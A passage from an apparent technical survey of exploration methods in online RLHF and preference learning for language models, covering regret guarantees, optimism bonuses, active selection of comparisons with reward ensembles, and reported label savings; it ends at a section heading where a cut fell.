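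DEPO's win rate depended heavily on the weight of its bonus. The best of four weights gave the 74.1 percent win rate on held-out prompts. A tenth of that weight gave 72.2 percent and twice that weight gave 72.4 percent, both slightly below DPO without a bonus. Changing β between 0.01 and 0.1 had little effect, but every run in that test included the bonus, so it cannot show whether exploration becomes more valuable as β shrinks.

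Another test is relevant to XPO's choice of response pairs. After three rounds, drawing both responses from the current policy gave a win rate of 92.5 percent on AlpacaEval prompts, while pairing the previous policy with the original reference policy gave 91.7 percent and a clearly lower average reward. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the reference policy's responses become too easy to beat as training progresses. XPO's reason for including those responses is strongest when β is small, because two samples from the current policy are then often nearly identical.

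DEPO also outperformed DPO on programming problems, where the preferred program was the one that passed more test cases. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 coding model trained with DEPO solved 62.5 percent of easy problems, 18.8 percent of medium ones and 9.7 percent of hard ones on the first attempt, compared with 57.6, 14.5 and 8.7 percent when trained with DPO. The gain was smallest on the hard problems, where correct programs are presumably rare and exploration should matter most.

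## Regret guarantees for online preference learning and their assumptions

"Regret" refers to several different quantities in papers on online preference learning. For example, DEPO bounds the number of lost comparisons, while the theory behind XPO bounds a shortfall in KL-penalized reward. A policy can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

### What each kind of regret measures

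Cumulative regret adds up the shortfalls of the policies used in rounds 1 to T. It matters when real users supply the comparisons, because each user receives a response from a policy still in training. A total of 100 over 10,000 rounds could mean that every response was worse by 0.01, or that 100 responses were worse by 1.

Measuring only the final policy's shortfall leaves out performance during training, which suits a developer who pays raters and releases the model afterward. A bound on cumulative regret also bounds this shortfall, because a policy picked at random from the T policies has an expected shortfall equal to the total regret divided by T. Reaching a shortfall of ε therefore takes on the order of 1/ε² comparisons if the total grows like √T, and about 1/ε if it grows like log T.

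KL-regularized regret, the shortfall in J_β, includes a KL penalty that users never notice. In the earlier two-response example with β = 0.5, a policy that always gives the better answer has a regularized regret of 0.216, although its plain reward regret is zero. Kang's measure counts only the response the reward model ranks highest, so it describes what users get from a system that always outputs that response.

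Preference regret depends on the comparison policy, which supplies the other response in each pair. Suppose the best response has reward 10, the current policy's response has reward 5, and the comparison policy's response has reward 0. The current policy wins 99.3 percent of its comparisons and the best policy would win 99.995 percent, so the preference regret is only 0.007. But a user shown the best response and the current one would choose the best 99.3 percent of the time. Low preference regret is therefore of little value to users unless the comparison policy is already good.

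### The guarantee for XPO

Xie and colleagues bound the KL-regularized regret of the best policy that XPO produces during training. After T comparisons, with high probability, it is at most about

(V_max + R_max) · e^(2·R_max) · √(C_cov · log|Π| / T),

leaving out a constant and logarithmic factors in T. R_max is the range of the true rewards, C_cov is the coverability, and |Π| is the number of policies in the class. V_max limits how far policies may stray from the reference policy, since no log-ratio may exceed V_max/β in size. Four times as many comparisons halve the bound. The bound applies to the best policy from any round, which need not be the last one, and picking it out takes extra validation data.

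The formula includes neither the reference policy's coverage nor a factor of e^(1/β). In the two-response example where online DPO can waste 134,000 comparisons at β = 0.01, the coverability is at most 2. The theorem also leads to a guarantee on plain reward, because β can shrink as T grows without ruining the bound.

With R_max = V_max = 1, a coverability of 3 and a million policies, reaching an error of 0.1 takes about 900,000 comparisons if the omitted constant is 1. An 8-billion-parameter network with 16-bit weights has so many possible settings that log|Π| could reach 89 billion. The theorem therefore shows what the number of labels depends on, but not how many a real model needs.

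The reward range matters most. The error includes a factor of e^(2·R_max), so the number of comparisons needed includes its square, e^(4·R_max). Raising R_max from 1 to 5 multiplies that factor by almost 9 million.

#### The proof in three steps

1. **Split the regret.** A policy's regret is the sum of the optimism part and the prediction-error part described in the previous section.

2. **Use optimism.** Suppose training minimized the optimism part plus a multiple of the mean squared prediction error on all earlier pairs. The best policy scores zero on this sum, so the policy that training selects scores zero or less. XPO's actual loss approximates the sum from noisy labels. The resulting error shrinks as labels accumulate and grows with log|Π|, because a larger class contains more policies that fit the noise by luck.

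3. **Limit the surprises.** Small errors on earlier pairs do not guarantee small errors on new ones, since the current policy may produce responses that earlier policies avoided. But whenever that happens, raters see those responses, and the mistake starts to count against the policy in later rounds. Coverability limits how often this can repeat. If the squared errors on earlier pairs add up to at most log|Π| in every round, the errors on new pairs add up to roughly √(C_cov · T · log|Π|) over T rounds. Dividing by T gives the rate in the theorem.

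The exponential factor arises because labels provide information about win probabilities, and the proof must convert errors in those probabilities into errors in reward. The sigmoid function has a slope of 0.25 where two rewards are equal, but only 0.0066 where they differ by 5. An error of 0.001 in the win probability therefore corresponds to a reward error of 0.004 in the first case and 0.15 in the second.

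### Why the comparison policy has to improve

Xie and colleagues described the exponential dependence on the reward range as intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, disproved this. They attribute the problem to lopsided comparisons, which a better choice of comparison policy can avoid. Their method, SE-POPO, which they presented at the NeurIPS conference, works in intervals:

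1. Use the reference policy as the comparison policy.
2. Train for T rounds with POPO, a version of DPO whose bonus favors a high expected win rate against the comparison policy.
3. Make the result the new comparison policy and start again from the reference policy, for about R_max intervals in total.

The proof converts preference regret into reward regret. If a response's reward exceeds its competitor's by at most 1, its reward shortfall is at most 20 · R_max times its preference shortfall. Low preference regret therefore implies low reward regret once the comparison policy is nearly as good as the current one. A poor comparison policy is still useful at the start. The best policy would beat it almost every time, so a policy with low preference regret must beat it clearly more than half the time, which requires its reward to be higher by a fixed amount. About R_max such gains cover the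 whole reward range.

SE-POPO needs on the order of d · R_max⁷/ε² comparisons, where d is the number of features that describe a pair. At R_max = 5, R_max⁷ is about 78,000, while e^(4·R_max) is about 485 million. At R_max = 1, the factors are 1 and 55, and the omitted constants could easily reverse which bound is larger.

The main theorem assumes that win probabilities are a linear function of the d features, although Chen and colleagues also extend it to a more general measure of complexity. The theorem also requires β to shrink faster than 1/√T, which equals 0.01 at T = 10,000 rounds.

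In the experiment, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained for three rounds with a reward model as the simulated rater. SE-POPO reached a length-corrected AlpacaEval score of 40.1, compared with 38.2 for XPO and 36.1 for DPO. Their win rates on held-out prompts were 73.3, 73.0 and 72.4 percent, respectively. Chen and colleagues do not report the spread across repeated runs. The DEPO paper lists the same three AlpacaEval scores to one decimal place, with POPO in place of SE-POPO, so the two tables may not be independent evidence.

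Chen and colleagues also tested the choice of comparison policy separately, using DPO without a bonus. Between the second and third rounds, the win rate against the starting model rose from 87.0 to 91.2 percent when both responses came from the current policy, but only from 86.8 to 89.4 percent when one came from the reference policy. This fits their explanation that the current policy soon wins nearly every comparison with the reference policy and learns little from them.

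#### Two ways for an optimistic method to fail

An optimism bonus doesn't always lead to informative comparisons. Li and Yan (2025) prove this in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* for VPO, the method that measures optimism relative to a calibration policy and draws both responses from the current policy. In their example, one response has reward 1 and two have reward 0, the reference policy produces all three equally often, and the calibration policy always gives the response with reward 1.

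With probability 4/9, the first pair contains only bad responses. The data then don't show how either bad response compares with the good one. The most optimistic estimate is that both are much better, so the next policy almost never produces the good response. Raters keep comparing the two bad responses, which doesn't test the mistaken estimate. With probability at least 16 percent, the regret stays above 1/2 for up to ½ · e^(r_max/β) rounds, where r_max is the highest reward the learner allows. For r_max = 1 and β = 0.1, that is about 11,000 rounds. The reference policy would have included the good response in five of every nine pairs.

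Taking one response from the reference policy, as XPO does, fixes that example but fails in another. Suppose the reference policy nearly always gives a bad answer with reward 0, and two rare answers have rewards 10 and 8. The bad answer beats the first about once in 22,000 comparisons and the second about once in 3,000. An optimistic learner that never sees the bad answer win gives both rare answers the maximum reward and uses them equally often. Comparing the two rare answers with each other would reveal the difference quickly, since raters prefer the better one 88 percent of the time.

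Li and Yan prove that this failure can last for about 11,000 rounds if each good answer has a reference probability of 1 in 11,000 or less. Their proof guarantees only a failure probability of 1/64 and a regret of 0.01 per round, but at β = 0.1 the actual regret of splitting evenly between the two answers is about 0.93. The example is consistent with the XPO theorem, whose factor e^(2·R_max) is 485 million at a range of 10. It also shows that, for this way of choosing pairs, a better proof could not remove all exponential dependence on the reward range.

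Li and Yan's own method moves both the calibration policy and the comparison policy forward every round. It measures optimism relative to the current policy, then compares a response from the resulting policy with one from its predecessor. Their regret bound grows like

κ^β · T^((β+1)/(β+2)),

times powers of the number of responses and the reward range. Here κ measures how strongly the reference policy can favor a response over one that raters clearly prefer to it. The exponent of T is close to 1/2 for small β and reaches 2/3 at β = 1. Li and Yan conjecture that any method without exponential factors must accept a slower rate of this kind.

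Their proof covers a single prompt and treats every response's reward as a separate unknown. A language model has far too many possible responses for the bound to apply directly. The lesson about comparison policies carries over more easily, especially since Chen and colleagues reached a similar remedy in a different way.

### Faster rates under a stronger penalty

In most of the guarantees above, regret is proportional to the error in the estimated rewards. With a KL penalty, regret grows with the square of the error, so a small error causes much less regret. In the two-response example at β = 0.5, overrating the better answer by 0.1 causes a regret of 0.0022, and overrating it by 0.2 causes 0.0083, almost four times as much. Without the penalty, the policy would always choose one answer, and an error large enough to reverse the ranking would cause a regret equal to the whole difference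 in reward.

This changes how regret accumulates. After t comparisons, a typical reward error is proportional to 1/√t. Over T rounds, the sum of these errors grows like √T, but the sum of their squares grows only like log T because each squared error is proportional to 1/t.

*Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) reduced the number of comparisons needed for an error of ε from about 1/ε² to 1/ε. Its guarantee also needs at least D²/β² comparisons, up to logarithmic factors, where D measures the reference policy's coverage. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) removed the coverage requirement with an algorithm called KL-UCB, which adds an uncertainty bonus to each estimated reward so that it very likely exceeds the true reward. The proof can then measure squared errors on the responses that the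 current policy produces. Total regret grows like (d/β) · log T, where d measures how often the rewards of new responses can be poorly predicted from earlier data.

Zhao and colleagues prove this only for noisy numerical scores, but they expect the extension to comparisons to be straightforward. Wu and colleagues proved a logarithmic guarantee for sampling without a bonus that does cover Bradley-Terry comparisons, but Wang and colleagues calculate that it contains a factor of (1/β) · e^(2/β), which is more than 10¹⁸ at β = 0.05. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) extends logarithmic regret to a broader family of penalties.

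A logarithmic rate also takes more rounds to appear when the penalty is weak. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) considers K responses with unrelated rewards. It proves that until T exceeds K/β², every algorithm has a regret of about √(K·T), up to logarithmic factors, on some problem. With 1,000 responses, this threshold is 400,000 rounds at β = 0.05 and 10 million at β = 0.01. The fast rates therefore help least when β is small, which is also when a policy has the most freedom to move toward responses that the reference policy rarely produces.

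### Guarantees without a reward function

All these results assume that each response has a single reward, which rules out cyclic preferences. Suppose raters prefer a brief answer to a detailed one, a detailed answer to a humorous one, and a humorous answer to a brief one, each 70 percent of the time. No set of rewards can produce this pattern, and no single answer is best.

A common alternative goal is a Nash policy, which, with the penalties included, no other policy can beat more than half the time. In the example with no penalty, a policy that always gives the same style wins only 30 percent of the time against one competitor, 20 percentage points below the guaranteed 50 percent. A policy that mixes the three styles equally has no shortfall. Its users may still receive a style they dislike, because the guarantee covers average win rates.

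Wu and colleagues proved logarithmic regret for this goal too, again with a factor exponential in 1/β. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, found that any strongly convex penalty, not only KL, gives the fast rate. A strongly convex penalty is one whose curvature never falls below a fixed positive level. With such a penalty, the shortfall from the Nash policy depends on the square of the estimation error, as it does with rewards.

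In their model, a matrix acting on the features of both responses determines the win probability, which allows cyclic preferences. Sampling without a bonus has total regret of about d⁴/(β · C_min) · (log T)², where C_min measures how well the available responses cover the d feature directions. The bound has no e^(1/β) factor, but it assumes good coverage, and d⁴ is about 69 billion for the 512 features that DEPO uses.

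The table converts these results to the number of comparisons needed for an average error of ε. It omits logarithmic and some smaller factors, and d is the number of features or a similar measure of complexity.

| Method | What the error measures | Comparisons needed | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPO | KL-regularized reward | e^(4·R_max) · C_cov/ε² | Bradley-Terry labels, exact minimization |
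| SE-POPO | Plain reward | d · R_max⁷/ε² | Bradley-Terry labels, linear win probabilities, very small β |
| Li and Yan's method | KL-regularized reward | (κ^β/ε)^(2+β), times powers of the number of responses | Bradley-Terry labels, one prompt |
| KL-UCB | KL-regularized reward | d/(β · ε) | Numerical scores instead of comparisons |
| Sampling without a bonus | KL-regularized reward | d · e^(2/β)/(β · ε) | Bradley-Terry labels |
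| The same, with cycles allowed | Shortfall from the Nash policy | d⁴/(β · C_min · ε) | Bilinear preferences, good feature coverage |

### What happens when the assumptions fail

#### The best policy is in the class

The optimism step in XPO's proof compares the selected policy with the best one, so the algorithm must be able to select the best policy. Suppose a model can't distinguish B from C and has to give them the same implied reward, although B is worth 0.4 and C is worth 1. Labels on C then raise the estimate for B, and labels on B lower the estimate for C. More comparisons reduce the noise but not this error, so regret may level off above zero. Exploration can make the model worse on ordinary prompts, because the extra labels on C make it overrate B, which is far more common.

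A larger network makes the assumption more plausible but also increases log|Π|. The proof gives no way to check from the labels whether Π is large enough.

#### Raters follow one fixed Bradley-Terry rule

Pooling labels from different people can violate the Bradley-Terry assumption even if every rater satisfies it. Suppose a third of raters rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B, with a reward gap of 2 between neighboring answers. Each group follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, but the raters as a whole prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 59 percent of the time.

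When preferences form a cycle, the fitted rewards depend on which pairs raters see. In the earlier example with writing styles, suppose raters compare only brief answers with detailed ones and detailed answers with humorous ones. The Bradley-Terry model then predicts that brief answers beat humorous ones 84 percent of the time, but the true figure is 30 percent. Online collection can expose this mistake, but no set of rewards fits all three comparisons. Each update changes the pairs the policy generates, and the new pairs change the best-fitting rewards, so the process may not converge.

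The rule also has to stay the same. If raters' standards shift, even the best policy for today's raters conflicts with the old labels, and the proof's limit on past errors no longer holds. Later sections discuss raters who make exploitable mistakes and models that influence their raters.

#### Training finds the minimum

XPO's guarantee assumes that training finds the policy with the lowest loss in every round. Because the loss is non-convex, training can stop at a policy that fits the labels but isn't optimistic, in which case XPO explores no better than online DPO.

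The difference in loss that training has to detect can be tiny. In the A, B and C example at β = 0.05, the policy that tries C has a lower XPO loss because its bonus is better by 3.5α per comparison. With the settings from the numerical illustration above, including 10,000 rounds and the theorem's unspecified constant set to 1, α is about 0.0001. The two policies' losses then differ by roughly 0.0003 per comparison, while the DPO loss is around 0.69. Developers can choose a larger α, but then the theorem no longer guarantees that labels will correct a wrong guess.

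KL-UCB has a different computational problem. Its bonus requires finding the two reward functions that agree on past data but disagree most about a new response, which nobody can do exactly for a large neural network. The practical methods therefore approximate the algorithms in the theorems. Collecting comparisons in a few large batches instead of one at a time is a smaller departure from those algorithms, and Xie and colleagues say XPO's guarantee still holds.

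#### Prompts keep the same distribution

The theorems assume that every prompt comes from one distribution, and they average regret over it. If no prompt becomes more than M times as frequent after release as it was in training, the average KL-regularized regret grows by at most a factor of M, because no prompt has negative regret. For example, suppose programming questions rise from 1 percent of prompts in training to 20 percent after release. An average regret of 0.01 could then become 0.2 if all of it came from those questions. The theorems give no bound for a kind of prompt that never appeared in training. If the distribution changes during training, the limit on how often new comparisons reveal unexpected errors also weakens, since each new kind of prompt can reveal errors that earlier comparisons could not.

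Chen and colleagues tested SE-POPO on prompts from AlpacaEval while keeping the training judge. Its win rate was 92.4 percent, compared with 91.3 percent for DPO, about the same advantage as on held-out prompts from the training distribution. They give less weight to benchmarks that also change the judge, arguing that the same people normally provide the preferences in training and in use. But paid raters and eventual users are often different people, and a guarantee about the raters' preferences does not extend to the users' if the two groups disagree.

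## Choosing comparisons by how uncertain the reward model is

An optimism bonus favors responses that might be very good. Active learning, another form of deliberate exploration, looks for the comparison whose label would improve the reward model most, even if both responses are probably poor.

The two approaches can choose different comparisons. Suppose earlier labels show that response A has a reward of 0.5, while response D could be worth 0.4 or 0.6 and response E could be worth −2 or −1. An optimistic method tries D, because only D might be better than A. But comparing A with E reveals more about the rewards. Depending on its true reward, E would beat A 7.6 or 18.2 percent of the time, while D would beat A 47.5 or 52.5 percent of the time. The gap is about twice as large for E, but knowing exactly how bad E is does not help identify the best response.

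### Uncertainty that labels can and cannot reduce

A reward model may predict a win probability of 50 percent because it has too little data (epistemic uncertainty) or because raters are split, which makes the labels random (aleatoric uncertainty). New labels will change the prediction in the first case, but in the second it is already right. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, point out that choosing pairs with predictions near 50 percent does not distinguish between these cases, and can use labels on pairs where the answers are mostly noise.

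An ensemble can separate them. Developers train several reward models on the same comparisons from different random starting points, and measure how much their predictions vary:

| Situation | Predictions of ten reward models | Average | Variance | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters are split | All predict 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 bits |
| Too little data | Five predict 90%, five predict 10% | 50% | 0.16 | 0.53 bits |

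The last column is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) uses this quantity as a proxy for uncertainty caused by a lack of data. Choosing comparisons by this quantity also tends to favor questions that people can answer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that some measures of informativeness select comparisons that are hard for raters, but notes that information gain is higher when the rater's answer is less uncertain.

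Researchers can also measure disagreement among raters directly by collecting several labels for the same pair. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) trains on such data sets, using the share of raters who preferred each response. If the total number of labels is fixed, collecting four per pair covers only a quarter as many pairs as collecting one.

An ensemble's variance is useful only if it is high where the reward model is wrong. Gleave and Irving tested this on human comparisons of summaries, using reward models with 417 million parameters. Each selection method could reveal 4,096 labels from a pool of about 93,000. For each label, it drew 16 comparisons at random and picked the one that seemed most informative. Picking the comparison with the highest ensemble variance did not significantly beat random selection, and neither did two other rules.

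Gleave and Irving then replaced the human labels with labels from a model whose win probabilities they knew exactly. The rank correlation between the ensemble's variance and its actual error was at most 0.36. They suspect that the reward models were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained model. They also caution that a fixed pool may understate the benefit of active learning, since newly generated pairs could be more informative. A later comparison of uncertainty methods, *RewardUQ* (2026), found that the reward model's size and starting point mattered most, and that most earlier work would have done better by starting from a model already tuned for reward modeling.

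### Infomax and Thompson sampling

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, chose among newly generated responses instead. For every prompt, Google's Gemini Nano model wrote 100 candidates, and an ensemble of ten small reward networks helped select two of them for labeling. The simulated rater was a reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro. They compared two ways of using the ensemble:

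- Infomax selects the pair whose predicted win probability varies most across the networks.
- Double Thompson sampling picks a network at random and takes its highest-scoring response, then repeats this until it has a second, different response.

In the example above, infomax would compare A with E. Double Thompson sampling would compare A with D, because no plausible reward function ranks E first.

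Infomax performed very well at first but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling, which needed only about a tenth as many labels to match the performance that passive exploration reached with 30,000. The labels were noisy. When queried twice on the same pair, the simulator gave the same answer only 62 percent of the time on average, as a 75–25 split among raters would produce. The language model stayed fixed, and the system answered by choosing the highest-scoring of 100 samples, so the experiment did not test whether a policy in training would also need fewer labels.

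Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, trained the policy as well. Their method, SEA, selects pairs with a reward ensemble and updates the policy with DPO or a similar loss. It picks the first response by Thompson sampling. How it picks the second depends on who supplies the labels. Live users should receive two good responses, so SEA picks the second by Thompson sampling too. Paid raters can safely see a poor response, so SEA picks the one whose comparison with the first has the most uncertain outcome.

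The experiments supported this distinction. Double Thompson sampling gave the best responses during training, and choosing pairs purely for uncertainty gave the worst. SEA's mixed rule for paid raters produced the best final policy, ahead of choosing purely for uncertainty. On a summarization task with models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters, SEA needed between a fifth and a half as many labels as passive online DPO.

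### "Efficient Exploration at Scale"

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, report the largest savings so far. Working at Google DeepMind, they trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 200,000 prompts covering writing, coding, mathematics and other subjects, with one comparison per prompt. They compared four algorithms:

1. **Offline RLHF** collects all the comparisons on the starting model's responses, fits a reward model and then optimizes the policy.
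2. **Periodic RLHF** collects 25,600 comparisons at a time on the latest policy's responses. After each round, it retrains the reward model and the policy from their starting points, using all the labels so far.
3. **Online RLHF** updates both models after every 64 comparisons without starting over. It samples 16 responses to each prompt and sends a random two to the rater.
4. **Information-directed exploration** works like online RLHF but uses an ensemble to choose which two of the 16 responses to compare.

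#### The ensemble and the choice of pair

Training 100 separate 9-billion-parameter reward models would be very expensive, so Asghari and colleagues used one large network with 100 small reward heads, which added less than 5 percent to the number of parameters. Each head adds two terms to a shared reward estimate, one from a small random network that never changes and one from a network that learns from the labels. The learned term can correct for the random one where there are many labels, so the heads' predictions converge there, but the random differences remain where labels are few. This builds in some of the variety that Gleave and Irving found lacking.

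Sixteen responses form 120 possible pairs. For each pair, the algorithm computes 100 predicted win probabilities, one per head, then sends the rater the pair whose probabilities have the highest variance. In one example, the task was to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral."

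This rule is infomax, which fell behind in the 2024 experiment. It probably works better here partly because the candidates come from a policy that keeps improving. Once the policy stops producing responses like E, infomax can no longer select them for labeling.

#### The collapse and the affirmative nudge

Earlier versions of online RLHF improved for a while and then collapsed. Lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier policy avoided the collapse, but gave worse results than the final algorithm. The solution was a small change to the policy update. For a response y compared with y′, the original update changes the log-probability of y in proportion to

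p(y beats y′) − 1/2,

where p is the reward model's prediction. If y has a 60 percent chance of winning, the weights are +0.1 for y and −0.1 for y′. The new version adds a small positive constant ε, which the paper calls an "affirmative nudge." With ε = 0.02, for example, the weights would be +0.12 and −0.08.

Asghari and colleagues do not explain why this works, but the sampling method may be the reason. If responses were sampled from the full policy, ε would have no effect on average, because it would reinforce every response in proportion to its existing probability. But in these experiments the policy samples each token from only the five most likely ones, so on average ε shifts probability toward those five and away from the others. This could counteract the kind of shift of probability toward unlabeled responses seen in DPO.

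The update also includes a KL penalty that discourages the policy from diverging from a moving average of its recent versions. The policy can therefore drift further over time than it could if the penalty used the original reference policy.

#### Measured and projected savings

Information-directed exploration used fewer than 20,000 labels to match the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000. The win rate is the average chance of beating the starting model on 1,000 held-out prompts.

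This tenfold saving reflects the whole method, including frequent updates, the affirmative nudge and the choice of pairs. Asghari and colleagues report that online learning and uncertainty-guided selection each brought large gains, but the tenfold figure combines their effects. Online RLHF with random pairs is a better baseline for judging what the ensemble contributes.

The paper's more striking figure, a 1,000-fold saving at a million labels, is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted the curve

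w(n) = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b)

to each method's results, where w is the win rate, n is the number of labels, and a and b are fitted constants. A saving that grows from 10-fold at 20,000 labels to 1,000-fold at a million implies that b is about 2.2 times as large for the new method as for offline RLHF. The projection extends the new method's curve to five times the largest number of labels in the experiment, and the offline curve to a billion labels, or 5,000 times that number.

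Both fitted curves approach a win rate of 100 percent, but in the 2024 experiment every method's win rate appeared to level off. Dwaracherla and colleagues attributed this to the reward model's limited capacity. If the new method levels off first, the saving at a million labels will be smaller than projected. If offline RLHF levels off at a lower win rate than the new method, it will not match the new method with any number of labels.

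#### One model as rater and judge

A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback supplied every training label and also judged the final responses. As in the gold-model experiments, the results therefore show how efficiently the algorithm learns that model's preferences, not how much the responses improved for people.

The simulator also follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The reward heads use the same model, so they describe the label noise correctly. Human raters may have lasting differences in taste that the Bradley-Terry model leaves out.

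### Selecting comparisons without a reward model

Some methods measure uncertainty with the policy itself, without a separate reward model. In *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) choose pairs of responses with a large difference in the reward that DPO implies, optionally after selecting prompts for which the policy's responses vary widely. This rule is meant to find pairs for which the implied reward strongly favors the wrong response, because DPO makes its largest corrections on those pairs.

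With GPT-4 as the simulated rater, the rule raised win rates by 1 to 6 percentage points on average. On movie reviews, 512 selected labels gave a win rate of 87 percent, close to the 88 percent from 768 random ones. On summaries, 512 selected labels gave a win rate of 60 percent, compared with 56 percent for the same number of random ones.

A large predicted gap does not indicate missing data. Choosing pairs with a large gap also becomes less useful as the policy's rankings improve, because most of those pairs are then already in the right order. *ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason the rule did worse than random selection in its tests on Llama-2-7B.

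ActiveDPO uses the same kind of uncertainty measure as DEPO and selects the pair with the highest uncertainty. DEPO computes its features from the fixed reference model, while ActiveDPO represents a pair by the difference between the gradients of the two implied rewards. These gradients describe how each reward would change with the current policy's parameters, so ActiveDPO's choices adapt as the policy trains. In each round it chose 50 of 3,000 pairs, and a reward model simulated the rater. With the same number of labels, it reached higher average rewards than random selection and two earlier methods, although Lin and colleagues note that the differences tend to shrink with larger models or very noisy labels.

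Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, tested the version of Muldrew and colleagues' rule that also selects prompts. On models with up to 7 billion parameters, it brought no consistent gain in win rate over random pairs, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. They suggest that random pairs from the current policy are already informative enough. The rule did help to prevent failures in one fragile case, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on harmlessness data. The model's average score on general benchmarks fell by 9.6 points with random selection but rose by 0.1 points with the rule. The random runs had a standard deviation of 15.9 points because some of them collapsed. Since the rule does not use a reward ensemble, these results provide little evidence about methods that do.

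Choosing pairs with a large gap can also work well when an ensemble predicts the gap. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 open models respond to each prompt and used a language model as the rater. Their best selection rules paired a response that might be very good with one that might be very bad. These rules outperformed infomax and double Thompson sampling, and the data they produced matched or beat data sets built without active selection, using as little as a sixth of the labels. A clear contrast may be more useful for training than a close comparison that settles a subtle difference in reward.

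#### How much a separate reward model adds

Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy without a reward model. Their best attempt did somewhat better than offline RLHF but was not competitive with online RLHF. They do not name the algorithm, so the result is not direct evidence against XPO or ActiveDPO.

A plausible reason for the difference is that online RLHF trains the policy on up to four pairs for every one that raters label. The reward model labels the rest, so each human label influences more of the training than it would in a method that learns only from human-labeled pairs.

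Liu and colleagues compared the methods more directly, using DPO and the same simulated rater for all of them. SEA beat both XPO and the method of Muldrew and colleagues. XPO did slightly better than passive online DPO with the 1-billion-parameter model, but worse with the larger ones. With GPT-4o-mini as the rater, XPO beat passive DPO but still did worse than SEA. In further tests, choosing pairs with the ensemble improved SEA's results, and training the policy on additional pairs labeled by the ensemble improved them again. The DPO loss is therefore compatible with efficient exploration, but a separate reward model makes better use of the labels.

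These results weaken the practical case for relying on DPO's implied reward alone. Most reported gains from optimism bonuses are relative to DPO without a bonus, which is a weaker baseline than online training with a well-tuned reward model. The results are consistent with XPO's regret guarantee, which concerns how the number of labels grows when good responses are rare.

### Savings with simulated and human raters

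The reported savings use different baselines, so they do not rank the methods:

| Study | Pair sent to the rater | Baseline | Reduction in labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | Two responses that might each be best | Passive sampling from a fixed model | About 10-fold |
| Muldrew and colleagues | A large gap in implied reward | Random selection | About 1.5-fold on movie reviews |
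| Liu and colleagues | A possible best response and its most uncertain rival | Passive online DPO | 2- to 5-fold |
| Melikidze and colleagues | A possible best and a possible worst response | Data sets built without active selection | Up to 6-fold |
| Asghari and colleagues | The most uncertain outcome | Offline RLHF | More than 10-fold |

All five studies used simulated raters, but Gleave and Irving's experiment, which found no benefit, used real human labels. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports a similar result outside language. Its main experiments on control tasks used error-free simulated labels. With crowd-sourced human labels, active selection did not beat random selection for any method tested.

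Neither negative result rules out that selecting pairs by uncertainty could reduce the number of labels needed for current language models. The control experiment combined labels from many annotators, a setting its method was not designed for, and none of the reward models learned those labels well. Gleave and Irving used small models and a fixed pool of summaries. A more decisive test would compare random and selected pairs of a current policy's responses, with people labeling the pairs and judging the final models.

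## The pretrained model's coverage as a limit on exploration

Choosing comparisons well saves labels only if the policy has already produced a response worth comparing. The best method of Asghari and colleagues picked each pair from 16 sampled responses. A response with a probability of one in a million would appear in such a set about once every 62,500 prompts. Finding rare responses therefore requires many samples from the model as well as labels from raters.

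Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, count labels and samples separately. They prove that an algorithm can succeed with few labels even if the reference policy has poor coverage, but that every algorithm in their framework then needs many samples.

### Labels and samples as separate costs

In Foster and colleagues' framework, a learner can obtain a numerical reward for any response it has sampled, and it can sample without limit. Their algorithms query rewards for two responses at a time and extend readily to comparisons. The theory covers linear-softmax policies, which Kim and colleagues also study. In these policies, d features of a response and a list of weights θ determine how its probability differs from its reference probability. This roughly describes a language model in which only the last layer is trainable.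 Extending the algorithms to ordinary neural networks is perhaps the most important question the work leaves open.

The coverage coefficient C_cov, which here stands for best-policy coverage instead of coverability, is the largest density ratio of the best policy under the KL penalty. For rewards with a range of R_max, it can never exceed exp(R_max/β). Their lower bound on the number of samples is, informally,

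min(C_cov, exp(R_max/β)).

The exact theorem is weaker than the informal version. For rewards with a range of 1, an algorithm must either label at least an eighth of all possible responses or draw on the order of min(e^(β²d/2), e^(1/(2β)), C_cov) samples. At β = 0.05, the middle term is about 22,000, compared with 485 million in the informal version. The first term reaches 22,000 only if the number of features, d, is at least 8,000.

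The proof uses a problem with one good response among many useless ones. A learner could guess weights θ that make the good response common, but in a space with many dimensions nearly every guess points in the wrong direction. Otherwise, it has to sample from the reference policy until the response appears. In this framework, the learner sees each sampled response's features but not its log-probability. Foster and colleagues made this simplification to ease the proof. Real language models provide log-probabilities, so the bound may not carry over to them unchanged.

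### A good response with probability one in a million

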